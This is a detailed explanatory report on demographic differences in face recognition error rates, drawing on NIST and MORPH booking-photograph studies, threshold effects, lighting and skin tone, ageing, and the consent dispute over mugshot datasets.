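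Researchers gave each person the race label that appeared on a clear majority of their photographs. One man had 24 photographs labelled white and one labelled Black, so they changed the Black label to white. If no label had a clear majority, researchers judged race from the face, after reading about race perception and practising on MORPH photographs whose labels they took to be correct. If they still couldn't tell, they used "Other". This procedure makes the labels consistent but not necessarily right. It can't detect an error that police repeated at every arrest, or any error for the 457 people with only one photograph.

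Most of the birth dates were easier to fix. The researchers settled 1,524 cases by simple majority and averaged the dates in 185 others where the dates differed by no more than about a year. They set aside the remaining 70 people as unsuitable for training. They expected the race and sex errors to have little effect on earlier research, but warned that the birth-date errors could distort work on age.

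Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, checked 53,633 MORPH images of Black and white people before comparing the two groups. They removed 259 images that contained no face, 140 repeats and three images that were too ambiguous to correct, and they corrected the details of 92 others. These were less than 1% of the images. Such errors can distort measured accuracy, because a repeated image forms a genuine pair that any algorithm will match, while no algorithm can match an image without a face to anyone.

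Race errors this rare cannot explain a large racial difference in false matches. Even if all 92 corrected images had shown Black people labelled white, they would have been less than 1% of the roughly 10,600 photographs labelled white, and fewer than one in 10,000 white impostor pairs would have consisted of two of them. Random mislabelling would also tend to shrink a real difference, because it makes the two groups more alike.

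### The dispute over consent

None of the people in these datasets agreed to help test face recognition. In a 2019 Slate article based on public documents and material they had obtained under freedom of information law, Keyes, Stevens and Wernimont objected that NIST's tests used photographs of arrested people, dead people, visa applicants and exploited children without consent. Some of the mugshots were taken before the person's trial. The three writers considered more diverse datasets insufficient and wanted stronger regulation, with policies written by ethicists and advocates for the groups concerned. They thought NIST unfit to write the rules.

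According to Biometric Update, NIST replied that other agencies collect the data for their own missions and that it uses the data in line with human-subjects review and the applicable regulations. It also said that the images from child exploitation cases had never left the Department of Homeland Security. The reply doesn't address the complaint that nobody asked the people in the photographs for their consent.

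NIST answered Keegan's questions about Special Database 18 more frankly, saying that as far as it knew, nobody had told the people in it, or their families, that they were included. NIST added that none of them had ever asked to be removed, but they would have had no reason to ask if they didn't know. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against discriminatory surveillance, told Keegan that meaningful consent is impossible during an arrest. In Cahn's view, the harm also continues after death because it affects a person's family and legacy.

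The testers' best argument is that only operational photographs can show how a system performs in operation. Grother and colleagues advise the owners of face recognition systems to measure how their algorithm performs on the images they use it on. Photographs of volunteers would come from different cameras and show different people, so tests on them might miss the errors that arrested people face. Without tests on operational photographs, the racial differences in false matches would be much harder to measure, and the people most exposed to them are heavily represented in the mugshots.

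This argument is much stronger for FRVT 2018, which stays on NIST's computers, than for the sets that NIST distributes. Special Database 32 is too small to measure the error rates that matter most. With one photograph each, its 518 people form 133,903 impostor pairs, so by the 3/M rule it can't reliably measure a false match rate below about one in 45,000, and dividing the pairs by race raises that limit. NIST also has less control over how people use the photographs it distributes. It limits Special Database 18 to biometrics research and forbids recipients to pass it on, but one group still used it to try to detect "criminal tendency" from faces, in a study that the publisher later retracted.

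A need for test data doesn't justify training on the same photographs. *Interoperable and Standardized Algorithmic Images* (Tucker, 2024) argues that mugshots are bound up with policing, addiction and mental illness, and that image generators trained on them reproduce the biases of mugshot databases when someone asks for "a mugshot". Tucker proposes ending the uncritical reuse of such data in training AI systems of any kind, rather than blocking the prompts.

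Newly collected photographs could avoid some of these objections, but it is hard to gather enough of them. UNCW now sells MORPH MultiMedia, a new set of photographs and videos of more than 3,000 people. With one photograph each, 3,000 people form about 4.5 million impostor pairs, enough to measure a false match rate of about one in 1.5 million. Searches of large police galleries need far lower rates, and testing those rates separately for each demographic group would take many more people.

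## False matches measured on booking photographs

The standard reference on false matches in booking photographs is the study Grother and colleagues published in December 2019. They tested the software of that time, so their results are now a historical baseline.

The researchers ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four American government collections: booking photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at border crossings. Only the booking photographs had race labels. For the other three collections, the researchers used country of birth instead and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

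In their summary, Grother and colleagues report that false match rates often differ between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. That range covers all four collections, and their hundredfold example compares countries of birth in the immigration portraits, so it is the wrong figure to quote for booking photographs. (Missed matches varied much less, usually by a factor below three.)

### The experiment on booking photographs

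The researchers tested 126 verification algorithms on booking photographs of people in eight groups, defined by race (American Indian, Asian, Black or white) and sex. Each algorithm made 3 million comparisons per group, all between photographs of two different people in that group.

They then set each algorithm's threshold at the lowest score at which no more than one in 10,000 pairs of white men falsely matched. This gave white men, the baseline group, an FMR of 0.0001 with every algorithm. They applied the same thresholds to the other seven groups and measured how far each group's FMR departed from 0.0001.

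The study's detailed example is Imperial-002, an algorithm from Imperial College London. Its false match rate (FMR) was 0.0068 for American Indian women, 68 times the baseline of 0.0001, and 47 times the baseline for American Indian men. Chance can't explain gaps this large, because in 3 million comparisons the baseline FMR would produce 300 false matches, while an FMR of 0.0068 would produce about 20,400.

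Most of the other algorithms also had their highest false match rates for American Indians, usually the women. Grother and colleagues say they do not know why the increase is so large. Increases of about tenfold were common for Asian and Black women. Most algorithms also had higher rates for women than for men, though the gap was smaller than on the immigration portraits.

Not every algorithm fits this pattern, and the order of the groups below American Indians varies by sex and algorithm. Some algorithms developed in China had a smaller increase for Asian and Black women. One of them, Yitu-003, still had an FMR for American Indians of both sexes that was about 25 times the baseline.

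Grother and colleagues deliberately give no average over the 126 algorithms, because a real system typically uses just one. The tenfold figure therefore describes what many algorithms did, and a police force would need to look up the figure for its own algorithm.

### What changes with the baseline group

In an annex on its search tests, NIST describes its use of white men to set the threshold for those tests as arbitrary. Other baselines are possible, and the choice greatly affects how the results read.

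With Imperial-002, an operator who wants an FMR of 0.0001 among white men needs a threshold of 1.3466, but getting the same FMR over all same-sex, same-race pairs together requires 1.4373. That is a large difference in practice, since a threshold of 1.3977 is already enough to cut white men's FMR tenfold, to 0.00001. The table gives approximate rates at 1.4373, where the target is 10 false matches per 100,000 comparisons.

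| Group | False matches per 100,000 comparisons at a threshold of 1.4373 |
|---|---|
| American Indian women | 50 |
| American Indian men | 25 |
| Asian women | 4 |
| Black women | 2.5 |
| Asian men | 1.6 |
| White women | 1 or fewer |
| Black men | 1 or fewer |
| White men | fewer than 1 |

The eight rates average about 10, as expected if each group supplied the same number of comparisons. American Indians account for nearly nine-tenths of the false matches, so the "overall" threshold is determined mostly by their false matches. If the pool had the same racial mix as the booking photographs, in which fewer than one person in a hundred is American Indian, the threshold would be much closer to the one for white men.

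With the same algorithm and photographs, Black women match falsely at roughly ten times the target rate at the lower threshold and at a quarter of the target rate at the higher one. A published ratio therefore means little unless the reader knows which group was used to set the threshold.

The differences remain when the baseline changes. At the higher threshold, 1.4373, American Indian women still have more than 50 times the false match rate of white men. But the ratios do change. American Indian women have 1.4 times the rate of American Indian men at a threshold of 1.3466, and about twice the rate at 1.4373.

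Operators of real systems face the same choice. Grother and colleagues imagine one who wants an FMR of one in 5,000 but finds it is five times higher for one group. Raising the threshold until that group meets the target pushes everyone else's FMR below the target and causes more missed matches in every group.

A separate threshold for each group would avoid this, but Grother and colleagues advise against it. The system would need information on each person's group before making a comparison. In their passport-check example, impostors could also look for stolen passports from countries with a low threshold.

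### Why random pairs understate false matches

These comparisons all paired people of the same race and sex. Testers traditionally paired people at random, a habit that Grother and colleagues think came from fingerprint testing, where family resemblance matters much less. With faces, random pairing makes an algorithm look safer than it is. If s is the share of random pairs in which both people belong to the same group, then

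FMR(random) = s × FMR(same group) + (1 − s) × FMR(different groups)

With equal numbers of men and women, s is one half. If the algorithm almost never falsely matches a man with a woman, the second term is close to zero, and the false match rate for random pairs is about half the rate for same-sex pairs.

Imperial-002's results on the immigration portraits fit this closely. For each of the 24 countries of birth, pairing people of the same sex raised the false match rate to 1.9 to 2 times the rate for random pairs. Also matching age group and country of birth raised it to about 12 to 80 times the random rate, depending on the country. Grother and colleagues also cite a laboratory study for the Department of Homeland Security, in which matching by age, sex and race raised a leading commercial algorithm's false match rate about a hundredfold.

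Matched pairs are also more realistic for verification, because a person using someone else's passport will usually choose one whose owner is of the same sex and a similar age and ethnicity. In a search, by contrast, the software compares the probe with everyone in the gallery, however different they are. Random pairs with the same mix of people as the searches and the gallery would give about the right total number of false positives, but would not show which groups those false positives affect.

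The booking-photograph experiment paired photographs of people of the same race and sex without regard to age, so its rates are probably too low for people of similar age. A group whose members are close in age could also have a higher FMR just because of that. On the immigration portraits, pairing people by age as well as sex and country multiplied Imperial-002's FMR by 1.3 to 2.1. If the effect is similar on booking photographs, differences in age spread could explain a gap between groups of up to about twofold, but not a tenfold one.

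### False positives in searches

The same study also tested gallery searches. NIST built three galleries of people aged about 20 to 40 and split each equally between two groups, so that neither group had more people to be confused with.

| Gallery | People enrolled | Searches for people not enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Black men and white men | 800,000 of each | 100,000 of each |
| White women and white men | 800,000 of each | 100,000 of each |
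| Black women and Black men | 500,000 of each | 100,000 of each |

The thresholds were again set using false positive rates for white men. The strictest allowed a false positive in 0.03% of searches for white men who were not in the database, and the loosest allowed one in 30%.

With many algorithms, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about ten times as high for Black women as for Black men at the same threshold. Grother and colleagues illustrate this with Imperial-000, an algorithm submitted in August 2019.

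A tenfold difference in false matches in an evenly split gallery would usually be smaller in a real one. In NIST's main booking-photograph collection, Black women are 7.4% of the people and Black men 19.9%. Suppose that two Black women are ten times as likely to match falsely as two Black men, and that false matches occur only within each group. In a gallery with that mix, the relative risk of a false match is 7.4 × 10 = 74 for a Black woman who is not in the gallery and 19.9 for a Black man who is not in it. The ratio is about 3.7 instead of 10 because the gallery has fewer Black women to match. NIST designed the tests to isolate one factor at a time and did not intend them to resemble any particular police system.

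Some search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positive rates between demographic groups. With Idemia-4, submitted in June 2018, the FPIR was nearly the same for men and women of the same race, and for Black and white men. Grother and colleagues also list algorithms from NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as having stable false positive rates. NEC-3 was on many measures the most accurate algorithm they had evaluated, so an algorithm can have similar false positive rates across groups and still be accurate.

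A search algorithm can use the whole gallery to adjust its scores, whereas a verification algorithm has only two photographs. In searches for people who were not in the gallery, Idemia-5's 50 best candidates had similar scores whether the person searched for was Asian, Black or white, and whether they were male or female. NtechLab-6's scores differed clearly between these groups.

These results are good evidence that large differences in false positives are not inevitable in searches. But the three FPIR tests covered only Black and white people, so they do not show whether the same algorithms would have similar false positive rates for American Indians, who had the highest FMR in verification. The results also matter only when the operator uses a threshold, rather than having the system return a fixed number of candidates.

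### A separate test on MORPH

Krishnapriya and colleagues ran a smaller test on MORPH, also in 2019. After cleaning, their data contained 42,620 photographs of 10,350 African American people and 10,611 photographs of 2,769 white people. They tested two commercial algorithms, which their licences did not allow them to name, and two openly available networks, VGG and ResNet, without further training on the booking photographs.

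With all four, pairs of different African American people tended to score higher than pairs of different white people. The African American group therefore had a higher FMR at any threshold an operator would plausibly use. It also had fewer missed matches, because its scores for two photographs of the same person were higher too. Krishnapriya and colleagues show the rates only in graphs, but Grother and colleagues describe the difference in false matches as an order of magnitude.

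Krishnapriya and colleagues then compared the two groups at equal FMRs instead, which hid this consistent difference. VGG and one commercial product looked better on white people, while ResNet and the other commercial product looked better on African Americans.

For ResNet, they also calculated d-prime, the distance between the average genuine score and the average impostor score, measured in standard deviations. It was 6.69 for African Americans and 6.59 for white people. ResNet thus separated the two kinds of pair about equally well in both groups, but around a different score, so one threshold could not suit both. (d-prime assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which these did only roughly, and it says little about the rare high scores that cause false matches.)

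The two studies support each other, since they used different collections and mostly different software, but they measure slightly different things. The tenfold increase in the NIST test is for Black women compared with white men, while Krishnapriya and colleagues combine men and women within each race. Both collections also consist of American bookings from overlapping years, so some people may appear in both.

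### Mislabelled identities, twins and siblings

Some apparent false matches might be correct matches of one person enrolled under two identities. The fingerprint links between arrests make this explanation unlikely, and two further checks on the figures from Grother and colleagues lead to the same conclusion for verification.

Suppose a group has 10,000 identities and every person in it is enrolled under two of them. Even then, two identities chosen at random would belong to the same person only about once in 10,000 pairs. Imperial-002 matched American Indian women in 68 of every 10,000 pairs.

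The other check compares match rates at the two thresholds. Raising the threshold from 1.3466 to 1.4373 lowers the FMR for American Indian women from 0.0068 to about 0.0005, which removes more than 90% of the false matches. More than 98% of genuine pairs of American Indian women still match at the higher threshold, so nearly all of the false matches would have remained if they had really been two photographs of one person.

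Both checks also count against identical twins as an explanation, since the algorithms confuse them at every practical threshold. Fraternal twins and other siblings look less alike, so the second check doesn't rule them out, but they are far too rare among random pairs. To explain the false matches, each woman in a group of 10,000 would need an average of 68 lookalikes in that group. More distant kinship within small communities could conceivably contribute, but the study has no data on it.

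On the immigration portraits, Grother and colleagues had a similar suspicion about Somali faces, which had the highest FMR with almost all the algorithms. The sample was large enough, with 1.7 million comparisons of Somali men. The FMR was also high when Somalis were compared with Ethiopians, and one person being enrolled twice is unlikely to explain those matches.

Twins and duplicate records matter much more in searches. A random pair is hardly ever a pair of twins, but a search compares the probe with everyone in the gallery, so it will find a twin who is there. Grother and colleagues estimate that the collection includes a few percent of American adults, so it must contain many twins and siblings. They give this as a reason why very low false positive rates were impractical. Imperial-000 missed half of the people who were in the gallery when its threshold was strict enough for an FPIR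 of 0.0001.

Even so, relatives are a poor explanation for the difference between groups. If they add about the same amount to every group's FPIR, they reduce the ratio between the groups' rates. Rates of 0.002 and 0.020 differ tenfold, for example, but if relatives add 0.001 to each, the ratio falls to seven. Relatives could produce a tenfold gap only if one group had many more of them in the gallery.

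### Small rates and weak algorithms

An FMR of 0.0068 is still less than 1%, and it may not matter in some access control systems, because impostors almost never try to get in. Where they do try, a hundredfold increase in the FMR is like replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one, a comparison Grother and colleagues make.

Small false match rates add up quickly over the many comparisons in a search. The table gives the chance of at least one false positive for a person who is not in the gallery, if an algorithm with Imperial-002's false match rates compares the probe separately with each of 1,000 people from that person's own group.

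| Threshold | American Indian woman | White man |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3466 | 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1.4373 | about 39% | under 1% |

An operator would choose a stricter threshold for a large gallery, but a stricter threshold doesn't by itself close the gap between the groups.

Weak algorithms are a more serious concern. The developers had submitted prototypes, some from universities, and not all were products a police force could buy. Grother and colleagues expect more accurate algorithms to have smaller differences between groups because they make fewer errors. The results on MORPH partly fit this expectation. The racial gap in FMR was larger for VGG, an older and less accurate network, and smaller for the newer of the two commercial products.

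But weak algorithms did not create the pattern. Imperial-002 was one of the better algorithms in the study, with the sixth-lowest average rate of missed matches in a test that compared immigration portraits with border pictures. The method also limits how far poor overall accuracy can inflate the results. Every algorithm had to meet the same FMR for white men, so a poor one needed a threshold strict enough to meet it, and the main effect was more missed matches.

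## Missed matches and the effect of photo quality

An algorithm misses a match when two photographs of the same person differ too much, because either the person or the photography has changed. Missed matches therefore depend on photo quality much more than false matches do. In their 2019 study, Grother and colleagues found that people labelled Black had the fewest missed matches on booking photographs, while people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the most on photographs from American border crossings.

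### Results on booking photographs

Grother and colleagues set the threshold for each of the 52 most accurate verification algorithms to give an overall FMR of one in 100,000, then measured the false non-match rate (FNMR) by race and sex. The best algorithms missed fewer than 0.5% of genuine pairs, and most groups' rates were below 1%. The FNMR was lowest for Black people, and higher for Asian and American Indian people than for white people. Women usually had a higher rate than men.

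The table gives the figures for Imperial-002 at the threshold of 1.4373.

| Group | FNMR, women | FNMR, men |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian | 1.70% | 1.21% |
| Asian | 1.43% | 0.51% |
| White | 0.77% | 0.62% |
| Black | 0.36% | 0.21% |

White men have about three times as many missed matches as Black men, and white women about twice as many as Black women. American Indian women have eight times as many as Black men, an unusually wide spread for missed matches.

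American Indians also have the highest false match rates with this algorithm, so moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Black women have more false matches and fewer missed matches than white women, which looks more like the simple shift in scores that Krishnapriya and colleagues found in MORPH.

The difference between men and women also appears in MORPH. In their 2023 survey, Pangelinan and colleagues describe a test with ArcFace in which women had a higher FNMR than men among both African Americans and white people. The gap was larger among African Americans.

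### The border-crossing photographs

Grother and colleagues also compared good portraits from immigration applications with photographs of the same people taken at the border. Border officers work quickly in crowded halls. Their photographs often have low contrast and poor resolution, and the face may be turned, off-centre or partly outside the frame.

On this harder test, the FNMR ranged from about 0.1% with some algorithms to more than 10% with others. Rates were highest for Africa and the Caribbean, followed by Eastern Europe. With the more accurate algorithms, the rate typically varied by a factor of two or three between countries, and it was almost always lower for people born in El Salvador than for people born in Somalia. VisionLabs-007, the best algorithm on this test, had rates below 1% for every group except Liberian and Somali women under 45, whose rates were below 1.4%.

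The difference in FNMR between men and women was smaller and less consistent than on booking photographs. Men had the higher FNMR among people born in Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica.

One test grouped people arrested in the United States by race label, and the other grouped travellers by country of birth. A Black American and a Somali traveller may differ in many ways besides their photographs, so the reversal alone doesn't prove that photo quality is responsible.

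A third test makes that explanation much more likely. When Grother and colleagues compared the immigration portraits with each other, again for people from the 24 countries, they found so few missed matches that they had difficulty measuring any difference between groups. The large differences appeared only when one of the two photographs was taken at the border.

### How a bright background hides a dark face

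Grother and colleagues saw that dark-skinned people were often underexposed in the border photographs, frequently because of bright lighting behind them. A camera that sets its exposure by the whole scene records less light when the background is bright. This darkens every face, and dark faces lose the most detail because they start closer to black. The algorithm then has to compare a well-lit portrait with a photograph missing some of that detail.

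Grother and colleagues report that this underexposure did not occur in the booking photographs, with their grey background and controlled lighting.

This explanation is based on looking at the images. Grother and colleagues did not measure brightness or contrast, try to relate errors to skin tone, or study the role of the camera. They suggested that a proper analysis would start with exposure, cropping and head angle, but warned that race and contrast are correlated and hard to separate.

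Height could also affect exposure, because the border cameras are mounted at a fixed height and an officer points them at the face. Grother and colleagues suggest that a very tall person may have strong ceiling lights in the background and so be underexposed, whatever their skin tone. If average height differs between countries of birth, height could explain some of the apparent effect of skin tone.

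### Years between photographs

Grother and colleagues caution that the low FNMR for Black people on booking photographs could come from differences in the time between photographs rather than from race, because ageing strongly affects missed matches.

Black men in NIST's main collection have more photographs each, on average, than white men. If this reflects more frequent arrests, their successive photographs may be closer together in time, with less ageing between them. But the average number of photographs per person doesn't show the actual time between photographs.

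An invented example shows how large the difference in timing would have to be. Suppose that an algorithm misses 0.2% of pairs taken less than ten years apart and 1% of pairs taken further apart, whatever the person's race. If 10% of the pairs in one group and 50% in the other are more than ten years apart, the groups' FNMRs are 0.28% and 0.60%. The ratio of 2.1 is about the same as that between white and Black women with Imperial-002, so timing could in principle explain the difference, but only if the two groups had very different arrest histories.

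Studies that follow the same people over many years measure ageing more directly. Lacey Best-Rowden and Anil Jain of Michigan State University fitted a statistical model to booking photographs from two police collections, one from Pinellas County. According to the university's news site, MSUToday (2017), they found that software could still recognise 99% of the face images up to six years later, but accuracy began to drop after that.

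A follow-up study, *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging* (Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain, 2017), applied two commercial products to 147,784 photographs of 18,007 people from Pinellas County and 82,450 photographs of 9,572 people from the Michigan State Police. Each person's photographs spanned at least four years. The model estimated an overall decline in scores and allowed each person's decline to differ from it, since some people change faster than others.

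At an FMR of one in 10,000, the better product could verify 99% of people for up to 10.5 years after the first photograph. Two or three years later, the figure was down to 95%. On the Michigan photographs, the other product reached only 5.5 years, or 8.5 years when the model assumed photographs of average quality. Some of what looks like ageing is therefore bad photography. (The vendor had trained this second product on the Pinellas photographs, so Deb and colleagues did not test it on them.)

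Race affected the same-person scores of both products even after accounting for elapsed time, so differences in timing are unlikely to explain all racial differences in missed matches. But on the Michigan photographs the demographic effects differed between the products, and Deb and colleagues think this is probably due to the products' training data.

Software has improved much since then, but matching photographs taken many years apart remains difficult. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* summarises NIST results from 2023, in which only three algorithms stayed above 99% accuracy when the search covered three million enrolled people and the photographs were taken 12 or more years apart.

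In another NIST search test, with good portraits and a gallery of 12 million people, the most accurate algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. But for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a weak score. An investigator who looks at the top of the list would find that person, while a system with a strict score threshold might report no match.

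### Different cameras, same people

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested the effect of cameras by having volunteers use many commercial capture systems. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) analysed a 2018 test of 11 systems with 363 people. One leading commercial algorithm scored all the photographs, so differences between the systems came from how they captured faces.

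The researchers estimated each person's skin reflectance, the relative amount of light the skin reflects, from an enrolment photograph. They modelled its effect on same-person scores alongside the effects of sex, age, height and eyewear. People with darker skin had lower scores and took longer to get through. Skin reflectance predicted both outcomes better than self-reported race did.

The effect was smaller for more accurate capture systems and almost negligible for the most accurate one. An algorithm that gives low scores to dark-skinned people on some cameras therefore does not necessarily do so on others. The DHS result suggests that better equipment or a better set-up could prevent much of the problem, even when the camera is not faulty. Grother and colleagues wrote that the camera was not at fault in either of their collections, and a camera may be working as designed when it darkens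 a face against a bright background.

Cook and colleagues measured scores rather than missed matches, so a system could have a clear skin-tone effect and still recognise everyone.

Larger tests showed the same pattern. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) examined 148 combinations of camera and algorithm and used a statistical procedure to select the factors that helped predict each combination's scores. The procedure selected the lightness of the face for 61% of the combinations and race for only 6%, and it never selected race without lightness. Taller people tended to have lower scores, as one would expect if camera height matters.

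Men had higher scores than women in 46% of the models, but that share fell by more than half when the enrolled photograph was a good one taken the same day. Much of the difference between the sexes may therefore come from day-to-day changes in appearance, which would also affect booking photographs taken years apart.

By the following year, the same team had measured volunteers' skin with a calibrated colour meter. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports skin-tone effects in 85 of 158 combinations. Skin tone was related to the scores of volunteers who identified as Black, but not of those who identified as white. This is consistent with underexposure as a cause, because somewhat darker skin would matter most for faces already near the dark end of the camera's range.

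These effects on scores can change who is recognised. In the 2021 DHS test, the median system failed to identify 3% of people with lighter skin and 7% of people with darker skin, according to Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy*. The best systems missed fewer than 2% of people in every group.

Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) reports that the 2022 test had fewer problems with algorithms than with cameras, some of which still had trouble exposing darker skin correctly. However, Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* describes a DHS study that found lower same-person scores for darker skin in 57% of cases.

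Systems in use can do better. DHS tested the identity-checking cameras at American airport checkpoints with more than 1,600 volunteers in 2023 and 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports an overall success rate above 99%. The matching rate was lowest for Black volunteers, at 98%, but DHS did not consider the variation significant. A difference of one percentage point is hard to measure reliably in a test of this size. If 400 of the volunteers were Black, a 2% failure rate would be only eight people.

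Some failures occur before matching. In a prototype for another airport programme, matching worked well, but the software that checked whether a photograph contained a face was right only 88% to 97% of the time. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* reports that this accuracy varied with skin tone, race, gender and age. A test that includes only successful captures would miss these failures.

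### Overexposed faces in booking photographs

In booking rooms, exposure may cause more problems for light skin than for dark skin. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues investigated why white women in MORPH have lower same-person scores than Black women in *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025). They studied only women to avoid complications from beards. Using a recent version of ArcFace, they scored 33,470 same-person pairs of photographs of white women and 82,572 of Black women. The average scores, calculated from their results, were about 0.72 for white women and 0.76 for Black women.

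They then selected pairs with more similar lighting and measured how much the gap between the groups' average scores shrank. They expressed the gap in standard deviations.

| How they selected the pairs | Pairs per group | Reduction in the gap | Rise in average score, white women | Rise in average score, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both photographs in a pair have almost the same median skin brightness | 1,000 | 46.8% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
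| No photograph has its skin brightness clustered around a single value, and at least one has several clusters | 3,000 | 57.6% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Each white woman's pair has a brightness pattern similar to that of a Black woman's pair | 1,000 | 30.6% | 5.9% | 3.7% |

The second method gives the clearest evidence of overexposure. When white women's photographs had a single cluster, it was usually close to pure white. In 40% of these photographs, at least a quarter of the skin pixels had a brightness above 240 out of 255, a level at which skin has lost much of its visible detail.

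After Pangelinan and colleagues balanced the pairs on brightness alone, between 42% and 69% of the gap remained, so lighting is only part of the explanation. The selected pairs may also show less ageing, because two photographs with nearly identical brightness are perhaps more likely to come from the same booking room within a short time.

Even so, their result suggests how exposure could contribute to both halves of the reversal. Bright backgrounds at the border leave dark faces underexposed, while booking-room lights leave some light faces overexposed. Wu and colleagues, also using MORPH, had already found that missed matches increase when both photographs are badly exposed or when their exposure differs greatly.

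*Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment (2025)* reports that underexposure harms recognition about equally for darker and lighter skin, but that overexposure does more harm for darker skin. The underexposure finding is compatible with the border results if dark faces are underexposed more often. The overexposure finding is harder to reconcile with MORPH. It is also indirect, because it is based on how much the error rate falls when the worst photographs are discarded. A smaller fall for darker skin could mean that the quality measure is worse at picking out bad photographs of dark faces.

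Booking photographs also vary more than the rules for taking them suggest. Vemury and Sirotin compared the skin colours in Special Database 32, the FBI's set of photographs of people who have since died, with the natural range they had measured on more than 1,000 volunteers. Only about 60% were within that range. A low FNMR for Black people in one booking collection may therefore not hold for another police department with different lights and cameras.

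### Which photographs to test on

An algorithm could miss Black people least often in booking photographs but most often at an entrance with a bright window behind the visitors. A test on booking photographs alone would therefore give the wrong order of groups for the entrance. Correcting for the entrance's higher overall error rate would not fix the order, because poor lighting affects some groups more than others.

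NIST's public table of differences in missed matches by region of birth now comes from comparing medium-quality airport entry photographs with good portraits. NIST names underexposure of dark skin, overexposure of fair skin and badly adjusted camera height as possible causes of the differences. The airport photographs show better than mugshots how imperfect lighting affects an algorithm, but the travellers in them are still cooperative and facing the camera. The order of the groups could change again with images from a street camera.

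Police are also unlikely to learn that a search has missed a suspect who is in the database, whereas a traveller whom the system rejects can try again or see an officer. Successes are much more visible. Police Professional's *Twenty years on the run. Five seconds on camera* describes how live face recognition in London picked out a 36-year-old woman from a photograph taken in 2004, when she would have been 16. Her case shows that a match across 20 years is possible, but to estimate how often such matches fail, the police would need to know how many other wanted people had walked past the same cameras unrecognised.

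## Tests of the causes: skin tone, lighting, hairstyle and face shape

Grother and colleagues measured large differences between groups in 2019 but did not investigate the causes. Most research into the causes has come from the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, and most of it has used MORPH.

Albiero, Zhang and colleagues chose MORPH for *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) because its uniform photographs make accidental differences between women's and men's images less likely, which lets researchers study one factor at a time.

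Some of the studies keep race and sex constant by taking pairs of photographs from a single group, then sort the pairs by one factor, such as brightness, and compare the error rates. Other studies choose photographs of two groups that match on one factor and check whether the gap in their error rates shrinks. Matching discards most of the photographs, so it requires a large collection. Neither kind of study is a true experiment, because nobody photographed the same man with and without a beard on the same day, and men with beards may differ from clean-shaven men in other ways, such as age.

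### Skin tone and false matches

News reports have often blamed dark skin for errors in face recognition. Comparing races can't isolate the effect of skin tone, because the groups may also differ in face shape and hairstyle. Krishnapriya and colleagues therefore used only images of African American men from MORPH in two experiments, which Pangelinan and colleagues describe in their 2023 survey.

If dark skin causes false matches, the men in falsely matching pairs should tend to have darker skin than the men in ordinary pairs. The researchers compared pairs of different men who scored just above the threshold for an FMR of one in 10,000 with pairs from the middle of the score distribution. Three people rated the skin tone in each photograph from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and at least two of them agreed on 93% to 96% of the photographs. For both ArcFace and VGGFace2, the ratings were almost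 the same in the two sets, with V the most common, followed by IV, VI and III.

Lighting can distort such ratings. One man in MORPH had 150 photographs, and software rated his skin mostly I to III because many of the photographs were over-exposed. After the researchers used the grey wall behind him to correct the colours, most of the ratings were III to V. They repeated the experiment with corrected photographs, six raters and an automatic measure of skin tone, and again found no clear difference.

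This is good evidence that skin tone does not have a large effect on false matches, but the experiments could have missed a small one. Almost none of the men had a rating of I or II, so the experiments mostly compared medium-dark skin with very dark skin. They also included no women. The result doesn't conflict with the Department of Homeland Security's finding that some cameras produced lower same-person scores for darker skin, because those scores affect missed matches rather than false matches.

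Evidence from other photographs is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite a study of celebrity photographs in which verification accuracy fell from skin tone 1 to skin tone 5 but was higher for tone 6 than for tone 5. They point out that the raters may have recognised the celebrities and judged their race instead of their skin. Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, find no consensus that skin tone is the main cause of differences between groups. They add that most studies estimate skin tone from images rather than measuring the skin itself.

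### Pairs that are too dark or too bright

Wu and colleagues measured the brightness of the faces in MORPH, then tested how it affects false matches, using ArcFace and a threshold based on white men.

The table gives false matches per 100,000 comparisons. "Well exposed" means the middle 70% of all photographs by brightness. "Under-exposed" covers the next 10% on the dark side, and "over-exposed" covers the next 10% on the bright side. "Strongly over-exposed" means the brightest 5%. A dash means there were fewer than a million pairs.

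| Group | Both well exposed | Both under-exposed | Both strongly over-exposed | One under-exposed, one over-exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9.6 | – | 25.5 | 5.2 |
| White women | 35.9 | – | 101.4 | – |
| African American men | 37.4 | 44.0 | – | 16.8 |
| African American women | 327.3 | 487.2 | – | 136.2 |

Two faces are more likely to match falsely if both are too dark or both are too bright, and less likely if one is dark and the other bright. A commercial algorithm had broadly the same pattern.

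Wu and colleagues attribute the increase to a loss of detail. When brightness varies less across the skin, an algorithm has less information for telling two people apart. For each face, they calculated the average difference between the brightness of a skin pixel and the mean for that face. For African American men, this figure was about 35 in well-exposed photographs but 24 in the darkest 5%. For white men, it was also about 35 in well-exposed photographs but 25 in the brightest 5%.

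Exposure does not explain the racial gap in false matches. Even when both photographs are well exposed, the false match rate is 3.9 times as high for African American men as for white men, and 34 times as high for African American women.

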